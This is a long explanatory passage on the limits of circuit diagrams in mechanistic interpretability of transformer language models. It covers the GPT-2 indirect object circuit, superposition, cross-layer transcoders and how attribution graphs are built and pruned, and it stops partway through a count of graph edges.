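# Limits of Circuit Diagrams as Explanations of Transformer Language Models

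## What is a circuit diagram of a language model, and what was it meant to explain?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding out how its internal parts produce it. Researchers who study language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, characteristically present their findings as circuit diagrams. A circuit diagram is a graph whose nodes stand for parts of the model, or for patterns in its activity, and whose edges stand for the influence of one node on another. Researchers draw each diagram for a single behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence, and offer it as a description of the mechanism behind that behaviour. The diagrams get larger as models and prompts do, and researchers disagree about how much of the computation the diagrams explain.

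### The parts of a transformer

The best-known example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, a small language model OpenAI released in 2019, continues the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model continues with "Mary", as a human reader would.

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers. This vector is the starting state of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every component reads from and adds to. Components called attention heads move information from earlier token positions to the current one, so information about "Mary" can reach the final "to". The other components, MLP (multilayer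 perceptron) layers, are blocks of neurons that transform information within a single position. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads followed by an MLP layer. At the end, the model converts the residual stream at the last position into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits are more likely to be predicted as the next token.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) showed, by rewriting the equations, that an attention head does two separable things. Its QK circuit determines where the head attends. The head computes a query from the current position and a key from each earlier one, and the better a key matches the query, the more weight that position gets. Its OV circuit determines what the head copies from those positions (the value) and how it adds the result to the residual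 stream.

Components only add to the stream, so at any depth it is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier components. A head in layer 9 can therefore read the output of a head in layer 3 directly.

### From computational graph to circuit

In a transformer's computational graph, the nodes are the model's components and the edges are all the direct paths by which one component's output can reach another. Some edges skip layers. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) used a graph of GPT-2 small with about 32,000 edges. The number depends on how finely the model is divided. A coarse graph has a node for each attention head and each MLP layer. A finer one may separate a head's queries, keys and values, give every neuron its own node, or repeat each node at every token position. The division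 also determines which influences count as direct, because anything that passes through a part without its own node becomes part of an edge.

A circuit is a subgraph of this graph, proposed as the mechanism behind one behaviour. The meaning of its nodes and edges varies between papers. In the circuit of Wang and colleagues, the nodes are attention heads, and an edge means that changing one head's output measurably changes another head's input in a way that matters for the answer. Wang and colleagues call this coarser than the original definition. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gave that definition, in which the nodes are features, patterns in a network's activations that researchers treat as single meaningful units, and the edges are the network's weights, the numbers fixed by training. A drawing can easily hide the difference, but weights are the same for every input, whereas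 a measured effect has been shown only for the prompts tested.

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) describes both versions in terms of causal analysis. In these terms, a node is a mediator, which means it lies on the causal path from input to output. Its importance is its indirect effect, which is how much some measure of the output changes when an experimenter changes the node's value but not the input.

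### What the founders wanted

Olah and colleagues studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, rather than a language model. They made three claims that they called speculative: features are the basic units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits that people can study rigorously, and similar features and circuits form in different networks.

Their standard case is a family of neurons that respond to curves, each neuron to a different orientation. A five-by-five grid of weights connects an earlier, cruder curve detector to a later one, and the positive weights in that grid trace out a curve. The later neuron therefore fires when the earlier ones fire all along an arc. From cases like this they concluded that one can "read meaningful algorithms off of the weights". To check this reading, they set a curve detector's weights by hand, and it behaved much like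 the trained one. They also said that such a claim could be proved wrong, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when the weights change.

Elhage and colleagues extended the programme to transformers. They compared their work to that of a programmer trying to turn "complicated binaries into human-readable source code". A binary is the compiled form of a program, which a machine can run but a person can hardly read. They started with models that had at most two attention layers and no MLP layers. In the two-layer models they found induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence. An earlier head copies information about each token to the position after it, and the induction head uses that information to find what followed the current token the last time it appeared. They acknowledged that they had made little headway with MLP layers, which hold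 two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

Olah's short essay *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (June 2022) gives the fullest statement of the analogy. It compares the network's parameters to the compiled program, its activations to the computer's memory, and its features to the program's variables. Olah concluded that the central task is to find the variables, since an instruction such as "add five to x" means nothing to a reader who does not know what x is. He also warned against expecting a short explanation, because the work should be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program. The founders promised an account, though not a short one, that a person could read and use to predict the effects of altering the network.

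The analogy is imperfect because an ordinary binary comes from source code that somebody wrote, while training produces a network's parameters directly, with no source code in between. This difference comes up in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*.

### How Wang and colleagues traced the circuit

In the sentence about the store, Mary is the indirect object of the second clause and John is its subject, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. Wang and colleagues generated prompts of this kind from fifteen templates with random names, places and objects. They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the subject. Across 100,000 prompts the difference averaged 3.56, and GPT-2 small gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A simple way to solve the task is to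 collect the names, remove any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether the model does something similar, and which parts do it.

The basic tool is ablation, which means replacing a component's activation with zero, an average or a value from another input to see what changes. Wang and colleagues found that replacing activations with zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the average output of earlier ones. They instead used an average over prompts from the same template with three unrelated names. This average keeps the information that the prompts share, such as the presence of a name in a given position, but removes which name it is and whether it has occurred before. Conmy and colleagues preferred to use the value from a single other prompt, and cite an argument that zeros and averages both push a model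 into states it would never reach by itself.

Ablating a head shows that the head matters but not where its influence goes. To find the edges, Wang and colleagues devised path patching, which tests one sender and one receiver at a time:

1. Run the model on an original prompt and on a copy with three random names, and record all activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with every attention head frozen at its recorded value, except the sender, which gets its value from the random-name run. Let the MLP layers compute as usual.
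3. Note what the receiver, say the query of a later head, would have been in this run.
4. Run the original prompt a last time with that value inserted at the receiver, let everything after it follow, and see how far the logit difference moves.

A large fall means the path carries information the model needs for the answer. Because the MLP layers are recomputed in step 2, an edge in the finished diagram can run through several of them, and the diagram doesn't show what they compute.

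The search worked backwards from the output. Three heads had a strong direct effect in favour of the right name (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, numbered by layer and then head, both from zero). These heads, called name mover heads, attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Passing a name through their OV circuits put that name among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

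Path patching into the name movers' queries helped explain why they attend to Mary and not to John. It identified four heads in layers 7 and 8. Patching these four heads shifted the name movers' attention back towards the first "John", so they are called S-inhibition heads, where S is the subject. The S-inhibition heads attend from the final "to" to the second "John", and the next round of patching identified heads that write at the second "John". Some of these attend back to the first "John" and others to the word right after it. The latter are induction heads, and patching into their keys identified two heads that copy information from one token to the next. The complete circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups.

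| Group | Heads | Active at | What the group does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | the word after the first "John" | Copy information about "John" one position forward |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | the second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | 4 | the second "John" | Give the same signal by way of the previous token heads |
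| S-inhibition heads | 4 | the final "to" | Pass the signal on and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | the final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise her logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | the final "to" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | the final "to" | Take over the copying when the name movers are gone |

The experiments also corrected the simple procedure in one respect. An S-inhibition head could pass on which name is the repeat, or where its first occurrence stands. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in outputs from prompts that kept one signal and reversed or randomised the other. If an intact signal counts as 1, a reversed one as −1 and a random name as 0, the logit difference comes close to

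2.31 × (position signal) + 0.99 × (name signal),

with an average error of 7% of the normal logit difference. So the model does not so much strike out the name "John" as strike out the place where "John" first stood. Nobody could have learned that from the model's answers to ordinary prompts.

The last two groups in the table are less clear-cut. When the authors ablated all three name movers at once, they expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. They included the eight strongest of these other heads in the circuit as backup name movers, a cut-off they call arbitrary, and only four of the eight closely resemble the heads they replace. They guessed that the negative name movers keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. McDougall and colleagues later identified one of these, head 10.7, as a copy-suppression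 head, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) includes it under that description in a new test of the circuit.

### Faithful, complete, minimal

Wang and colleagues then evaluated their circuit using three criteria that have become classic. All three use F(C), the average logit difference after ablating every attention head outside the circuit C. For the full model M, F(M) is 3.56.

Faithfulness is how closely the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside the circuit is ablated. In a faithful circuit, the gap between the model's score, F(M), and the circuit's score, F(C), is small. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's performance. However, only attention heads were ablated, so the 87% is the performance of 26 heads working together with all twelve MLP layers.

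A faithful circuit can still miss part of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A diagram of just one would be perfectly faithful, but it would fail a second criterion, completeness. A circuit is complete if, for any set K of its nodes, removing K from the circuit and removing K from the whole model leave about the same logit difference. In this example, removing every node of the diagrammed circuit leaves nothing in the diagram to produce the answer, while the model can still produce it with the other circuit. Nobody can test every set K, because the number of sets grows exponentially with the number of nodes. Wang and colleagues tried random sets and whole groups of heads, and their circuit did well on both. But it proved incomplete on their hardest test, in which they built sets node by node to make the discrepancy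 as large as possible and found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

Minimality requires that the circuit contain no unnecessary nodes. For each node, there should be some set K of other nodes such that removing the node after removing K has a real effect on the circuit's performance. Every head passed, though for some the effect was only about 1% of the model's logit difference.

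Faithfulness was the weakest of the three criteria. For comparison, Wang and colleagues built a naive circuit of thirteen heads, without backups or negative heads, and it differed from the model by only 0.1, less than the full circuit did. Removing heads at random or in whole groups showed that it was less complete. Answering a narrower question can take even fewer heads. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, asked only which heads carry the answer. They replaced the outputs of a set of heads with outputs from a prompt that has a different answer, and looked for the smallest set that makes the model switch to that answer. In two training runs of one language model that differed only in random seed, the smallest sets they found for the same task had one head in one run and five in the other. But a set that carries the answer need not include the heads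 that work it out. In the circuit of Wang and colleagues, for example, earlier heads determine which name the name movers copy.

The circuit did yield the kind of prediction the founders had asked for. If the model finds the right name by detecting which one is repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, and the share of prompts on which the model preferred the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23%. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the share was 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of adding the sentence without knowing the circuit. Researchers still use the 26 heads as a reference point, and *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses them to examine whether a circuit also accounts for the model's mistakes.

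### Superposition and the move to features

Attention heads are large units, more like subroutines than variables in Olah's analogy. Many neurons are hard to describe simply, although they seem the natural candidates for variables. Olah and colleagues had already found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Their weights are hard to interpret because, if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

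The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. If each feature has its own direction and these are only nearly perpendicular, an active feature looks like faint activity in several others. This interference does little harm as long as features are sparse, meaning each is rarely active and few are active together.

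In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that training can produce this arrangement. They trained a tiny network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. The network computes h = Wx to compress the features x, and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) to recover them. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, which removes faint interference. When the features were usually active, the network stored the two most important and dropped the other three. As they made the features sparser, it stored more than two, at angles to one another. This never happened without the ReLU. The experiment shows only that the arrangement is possible in a toy network, and they say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. But it offers a reason why polysemantic neurons should be common, and it implies that the units worth drawing are directions that don't correspond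 to any single neuron or head.

An experimenter can go through a model's neurons one by one, but finding directions that do not line up with neurons requires an extra module, as Mueller and colleagues point out. The usual choice is a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set, called the dictionary. The method grew quickly. The index of Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* lists features from a one-layer transformer in October 2023, features from the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024, and, in March 2025, diagrams that trace how a model responds to a single prompt, now known as attribution graphs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same progression across the field, from the vision circuits of 2020 through indirect object identification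 to features from models with billions of parameters.

The restriction to a single prompt is a consequence of superposition. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, explain that superposition also affects weights. Two unrelated features can have a sizeable weight between them only because their directions overlap with those of other features. Avoiding these interference weights was their main reason for studying attribution graphs, and they regard such weights as a central obstacle to finding circuits that describe a model in general. In the old analogy to a computer program, researchers gained better variables but settled for now for a trace of one run instead of the source code.

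### Three separate complaints

Critics say that circuit diagrams get too big, that they leave steps out, and that even a complete diagram might not be an explanation. These complaints require different evidence, and fixing one problem can make another worse.

The circuit for Mary and John needs 26 attention heads to account for a behaviour that can be stated in one line, in a model that is tiny by current standards. A diagram with thousands of features could be entirely accurate and still be too complex for anyone to understand. Whether that happens depends on how many parts the diagram has and how many a reader can follow.

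Comparing the diagram with the model shows what the diagram omits. Wang and colleagues left out the MLP layers, although the model cannot do the task when all the MLP layers after the first are ablated. They also did not find out why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. Including these things would require more nodes and make the diagram bigger.

Even a small and complete circuit diagram might not explain a model's behavior, because knowing which parts influence which others need not reveal what they compute. The indirect object circuit is readable largely because its heads have names such as "name mover" and fit into a three-step procedure. Researchers supplied the names and the procedure, drawing on their own ideas and separate experiments on the heads. Readers would learn much less from a graph with the same edges but only numbers to label its 26 nodes.

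## How is the diagram for a single prompt drawn?

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced the attribution graph, a circuit diagram for one prompt in which the nodes are active features and the edges are linear effects between them. The paper's introductory example uses 18L, a small Anthropic research model with 18 layers. Given the words "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", 18L completes the invented acronym with "DAG". The paper also includes graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models at the time. The published figure for the acronym is a simple diagram of labelled boxes and arrows. To produce it, the researchers first approximate the model, then compute the edges of a very large graph, and then remove or merge most of that graph.

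### From MLP layers to features

Wang and colleagues drew attention heads as nodes and included the MLP layers in the edges. Attribution graphs instead have nodes for features, which stand in for the MLP layers, and include the attention heads in the edges.

Sparse autoencoders show which features are present at one point in the model but not how an MLP layer turns one set of features into the next, so they are not well suited to this job. Because that step is nonlinear, the effect of one feature on another depends on what else is active. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the step. It learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input, with a sparse set of features in between. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, had already traced circuits with a separate transcoder for each layer. Ameisen and colleagues instead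 trained a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one.

At layer ℓ, the transcoder computes its feature activations as

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ)),

where x(ℓ) is the residual stream and E(ℓ) is the encoder matrix. Each row of E(ℓ) is the encoder vector of one feature, the direction to which that feature responds. JumpReLU keeps a value that exceeds a threshold and sets any other value to zero. The transcoder then reconstructs the MLP's true output, y(ℓ), from the features of this layer and all earlier ones:

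ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ).

Each column of the decoder matrix D(1→ℓ) is a decoder vector, the vector that one layer-1 feature adds at layer ℓ per unit of activation.

Training minimises the sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss adds up the squared error ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² over all layers. The sparsity loss is

λ × Σ tanh(c × ‖dᵢ‖ × aᵢ),

where the sum runs over every feature *i* in every layer, dᵢ is all of that feature's decoder vectors joined into one, and λ and c are constants that the researchers choose. The tanh function levels off at 1, so this loss comes close to counting the active features. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to match.

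The largest dictionary for 18L had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku, the commercial model, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%. By this measure, even the best dictionary for Haiku missed about a fifth of what the MLP layers did.

Training such a dictionary takes a lot of computation up front. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that 5 million features for an open model with 9 billion parameters would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip. A university could train a dictionary for a smaller model. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained about a million features for Llama-3.2-1B, an open model from Meta, in 17 hours on eight of these chips.

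The extra decoders shorten the paths in the diagram. Models often keep information legible by writing it again, more strongly, in layer after layer. With a separate transcoder for each layer, every repetition becomes a new node. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven made entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced all of them to features in layer 1. On a similar prompt, the average path from the tokens to the output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer ones.

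But the model may not use the shorter path. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then the Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other through several layers. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this exchange. If the exchange also happens in the model, the cross-layer graph is wrong about the mechanism, as Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge.

### A model that is exact for one prompt

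Replacing the MLP outputs with the transcoder's reconstructions gives a replacement model. It only roughly matches the original, because small errors in early layers grow in later ones. Even with the largest dictionary, the replacement for 18L chose the same next token as the original on just half of the test prompts, after Ameisen and colleagues had excluded the easiest ones. They therefore build a local replacement model, corrected so that it matches the original exactly on one prompt. To do this, they run the original model on the prompt, record what happens, and make two kinds of change to the replacement model.

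The first is to add an error term to the reconstruction at every layer and token position. Each term is a constant equal to the difference between the MLP's real output and the reconstruction. In the graph, it becomes an error node. This node influences other nodes but has no incoming edges, and nobody can say what it means.

Ameisen and colleagues also freeze the remaining nonlinear steps, attention and normalisation. Each attention head keeps the attention pattern it had in the recorded run, so its OV circuit still operates but its QK circuit does not. The graph therefore shows what information a head moved, but not why the head attended there. Before a component reads the residual stream, the model normalises the stream by dividing it by a measure of its size. They hold those divisors at their recorded values.

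On the chosen prompt, the resulting model has exactly the same activations and outputs as the original. The error terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the features are the right ones. The match would be exact even if the dictionary reconstructed nothing, because the error nodes would then contain all of the MLP computation. Ameisen and colleagues compare their construction to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. They have to test separately whether the two models work in the same way, by perturbing both and comparing the responses.

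### What an edge measures

An attribution graph has four kinds of node. Embedding nodes stand for the tokens of the prompt, feature nodes for the active features at each position, error nodes for what the features miss, and output nodes for the likeliest next tokens. The weight of the edge from a source feature *s* to a target *t* is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the virtual weight between the two.

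The virtual weight measures how strongly the source's output drives the target, per unit of the source's activation. To calculate it, one takes each decoder vector that the source writes before the target's layer, carries it forward through the frozen model to where the target reads, and computes its dot product with the target's encoder vector. The virtual weight is the sum of these dot products. A vector can take many routes to the target. At each layer, it either stays at its token position unchanged or moves to a later position through an attention head, which multiplies it by the head's OV matrix and the recorded attention weight. The calculation includes every route that passes through no other feature.

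Since the only nonlinearity left is each feature's own threshold, a feature's input is exactly the sum of its incoming edges, though some of these may start at error nodes. Suppose a source has an activation of 4 and a virtual weight of 0.5 to a later feature, so the edge between them has a value of 4 × 0.5 = 2. If the later feature's only other incoming edge has a value of −0.5, its input is 1.5, and it is active if its threshold is below 1.5.

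Earlier methods gave less precise edges or took more work. Path patching needs new runs of the model for each pair of sender and receiver. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe two approaches to feature circuits that came before this one: ablating the active features one at a time, which is slow, and estimating the effects from gradients, which is fast but less accurate. In the frozen model, a single backward pass from a target gives the exact weight of every edge into it. (A backward pass is the procedure that training uses to work out how each part of a network affects a result.)

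This precision holds for only one prompt. On another prompt, the source would have a different activation and the heads would attend elsewhere, so the edge would change. The founders of the field wanted edges that hold for every input. Ameisen and colleagues still regard this goal as the "North Star" of circuit research and say that their own graphs fall short of it.

### How pruning works

With about a hundred features active at each position, even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore keep only the nodes and edges that have the most influence on the output. A node's direct edge to the output is a poor guide to that influence, because a feature can act mainly through other features. Their method adds up all the paths:

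1. Replace every edge weight with its absolute value, so that edges which suppress a node count as much as edges which excite it.
2. For each node, divide the incoming edges by their total, so that they sum to 1. Each edge is now the share of the target's input that comes from one source. Call the table of these shares A.
3. Compute the total influence of every node on every other, B = A + A² + A³ + …

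The entries of A are the direct influences. The entries of A² are the influences along two-step paths, where the strength of a path is the product of its shares, and higher powers of A cover longer paths in the same way. Edges only run forward through the model, so every path ends and the sum A + A² + A³ + … has finitely many nonzero terms. The sum equals (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix, and a computer can calculate this without listing any paths.

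Suppose a graph has one token, two features and one output. Feature 1 gets all its input from the token. Feature 2 gets half from the token and half from feature 1. The output gets 0.2 of its input from feature 1 and 0.8 from feature 2.

| Influence on the output | Token | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct (A) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| In two steps (A²) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| In three steps (A³) | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
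| Total (B) | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Feature 1's total influence on the output is 0.6, three times the weight of its direct edge, because it also supplies half of feature 2's input, and feature 2 supplies most of the output's input. The token has no direct edge to the output, but its total influence is 1.0 because everything in this graph traces back to it.

The researchers then rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones that together account for 80% of the total influence. If there are several candidate tokens, they weight each by its probability. They prune the remaining edges the same way with a threshold of 98%, scoring each edge by its share of the target node's input times that node's influence. These settings usually leave about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500.

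The 80% threshold applies to the total of the scores, so it should not be read as the share of the behaviour that the smaller graph explains. A path counts once for every node it passes through, which is why the three scores in the example add up to 2.4. Ameisen and colleagues say only that the 80% corresponds "very roughly speaking" to the influence they keep. They call their choice of thresholds arbitrary, a compromise between preserving the important paths and producing a graph that people can handle.

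Ignoring signs also hides cancellation. If a node receives +5 from one source and −4 from another, its net input is 1, but the method gives the two sources shares of 5/9 and 4/9. The ranking shows that both sources matter, but a reader has to check the signed edges to see that they nearly cancel.

### What pruning costs

Ameisen and colleagues use a score they call completeness to measure how much a graph leaves unexplained. It is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens rather than error nodes, with each receiving node weighted by its influence on the output. When they score a pruned graph, they count the removed nodes as errors too. Unlike the completeness that Wang and colleagues tested, this score can be calculated from the graph without further experiments on the model.

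For another acronym prompt, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG", they reported the effect of four thresholds:

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers its completeness by 0.04, whereas cutting it from 55 to 27 lowers it by 0.12, about ten times as much per node removed. There is therefore a good case for discarding the many weak nodes, but a diagram small enough to take in at once leaves out a good deal. At the default setting, 30% of the weighted input comes from outside the graph, even for a prompt of a few words.

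Completeness is also the more lenient of the two scores that Ameisen and colleagues use, because it gives partial credit for broken paths. The replacement score is the share of the output's input that can be traced back to the tokens rather than to error nodes. Suppose that pruning removes feature 1 from the small graph above. The output then gets 0.8 of its input from feature 2, which gets 0.5 of its own input from the token. Weighting the output by 1 and feature 2 by its influence of 0.8 gives a completeness of (0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / 1.8, or 0.67. But the only unbroken path runs from the token through feature 2 to the output, and its strength is 0.5 × 0.8, so the replacement score is 0.4.

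The two scores can also diverge on real prompts. Ameisen and colleagues drew two graphs for the sentence "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model continues with "telephone". Completeness was 0.80 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.78 with per-layer transcoders, while the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. Although the two graphs are almost equally complete, a reader tracing the computation back toward the prompt would get much further with the first.

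Training the dictionary to use fewer features can also make the graph sparser. In a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors compared this approach with pruning on GPT-2. For a graph of a given size, they got the best replacement scores by combining the two. They recommend training a dictionary with five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the extra ones.

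### From the pruned graph to the published figure

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. People do most of the remaining work. They start by labelling each feature based on the texts that activate it most strongly, the tokens it makes more or less likely, and the features it connects to. Features near the model's input and output are the easiest to label, because they tend to respond to a particular word or promote a particular next token. Those in the middle layers are more abstract. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from labels written by a language model, but generally found human labels more reliable.

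Human labels can be wrong too. Ameisen and colleagues could check every feature for two-digit addition against all 10,000 possible problems, which few other subjects allow. They found numerous mistakes in the labels they had based on example texts alone. For instance, they had labelled one feature as representing any sum ending in 5, when it actually detects one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9.

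Ameisen and colleagues then merge features into groups, which they call supernodes. In the graph for "DAG", three features are active at the word "Digital", and they respond to the word in different contexts and with different capitalisation. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, and all three features excite the same later nodes, so they go into one box. An arrow between two boxes shows the average share of the target features' input that comes from the source group. The average gives more weight to target features that get most of their input from outside their own group.

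The researchers have no fixed rule for grouping features into supernodes, the labeled boxes in the diagram. Depending on the point they want to make, they group features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar tokens or have similar edges. They tried to automate the grouping by clustering, but no method produced all the groups they needed. A supernode's label can therefore be more precise than its contents. In the graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one supernode contains features for the name "Michael" and for other celebrities, as well as a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan.

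Grouping by hand is slow, and others have since tried to automate it. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method that reduces the labour of producing labelled supernodes. *ADAG* (2026) describes a pipeline that starts from the model and produces groups with written descriptions. Its nodes are the model's own MLP neurons instead of learned features. Automation makes grouping faster and easier to repeat, but someone still has to judge whether the groups correspond to steps in the model's computation.

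In the finished figure for "DAG", three main paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each word's features excite features that promote its first letter in the right position, such as "say D_" for a D in first position. These feed into a group labelled "say DAG", and from there into the output. Along the way, "say _A" also contributes to a group labelled "say DA_". Other boxes represent that the text is in the middle of an acronym and that the N is already there. The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where the heads attend, which their method leaves out.

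The figure is a selection from the pruned graph. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour such selections account for, because they often leave out parts that the model needs but that they consider "boring", such as features that indicate that a prompt is a maths problem, and these omissions would lower the score. They also say that their published accounts simplify even the limited understanding that the full graphs provide.

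Drawing only a handful of boxes is a reasonable way to present one mechanism among many, and the researchers do test the mechanisms they present. When they suppressed the features for "Digital" or for "Analytics" in 18L, activity in the "say DA_" group fell, as expected from the arrows. But such an experiment can only confirm the parts that are in the figure. The completeness score of 0.70 is for a pruned graph with 55 nodes, and there is no such score for the few boxes that most readers see. Readers therefore cannot tell how much of the computation the researchers left out, or how much of what they left out was really boring.

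### Tools and replications

Ameisen and colleagues published their method in March 2025. Two months later, Anthropic released circuit-tracer, a free library that uses the method to draw attribution graphs for open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025). People can also make and explore the graphs on the website Neuronpedia without writing code. According to Lindsey and colleagues, users had generated more than 7,000 graphs there by the time of the joint review in August 2025. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, wrote a separate library, and the company Goodfire built an internal version to study how GPT-2 compares numbers.

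These groups reproduced many of the original findings, including one of the best known, which concerns the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". In Anthropic's models, the graph included an intermediate step through Texas features. Hanna and colleagues found the same step in Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model's most likely answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the step through the state is real, and not a product of one company's models or one group's dictionary. However, the interventions were strong, with the California features set to ten times their original value. The joint review also reports that the graphs contain uninterpretable components and missing pieces, and often have too many error nodes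 to trace the important circuits.

Researchers have since applied the basic method in other settings, usually with some part changed. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a model that takes images as well as text, using per-layer transcoders and human experts who derive the final circuit from the graph. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) averages the activations over each turn of a conversation, so that each node describes a whole message rather than a single token. A Neuronpedia newsletter (2026) lists a tool that adds attention to the graphs.

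Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used the method on five models from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, the largest with 14 billion parameters. They studied how a model chooses between "a" and "an" before it has written the noun. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the graph for the largest model contained features for "accountant", which excited features that promote "an". The software kept at most 7,500 feature nodes per graph and took a minute or two to compute a graph for the largest model. Hanna and Ameisen could therefore draw a graph for every example in their datasets, but they inspected and labelled only a subset by hand. To measure how much planning features, such as those for "accountant", mattered across all the examples, they wrote a program to find them and then changed their activations in the model. Setting the activations to zero made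 the models less likely to write "an" where it was correct, but had almost no effect where "a" was correct.

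## How fast do nodes and edges multiply as models grow?

Papers on circuit size report three different numbers: the number of edges in the model's whole computational graph, the number of edges or nodes in the circuit found inside it, and the circuit's share of the whole. That share falls whenever the graph grows faster than the circuit, even if the circuit is growing too. A paper can therefore correctly report that circuits become sparser in larger models even though their diagrams become harder to read.

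### Counting the whole graph

We can calculate the size of the whole graph from the model's design alone. Suppose the nodes are the token embeddings, every attention head, every MLP layer and the logits. Each head has three inputs, because its queries, keys and values can each draw on different earlier components. Since all components add their output to the same residual stream, every input has one edge from every component before it.

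Let L be the number of layers and H the number of heads in each. A layer then has H + 1 components that write to the stream: its heads and its MLP. The edges fall into three groups, according to where they end:

- A head with *i* layers before it can read the embeddings and (H + 1)*i* earlier components, through each of its three inputs. Adding this up over all heads and layers gives 3H[L + (H + 1)L(L − 1)/2].
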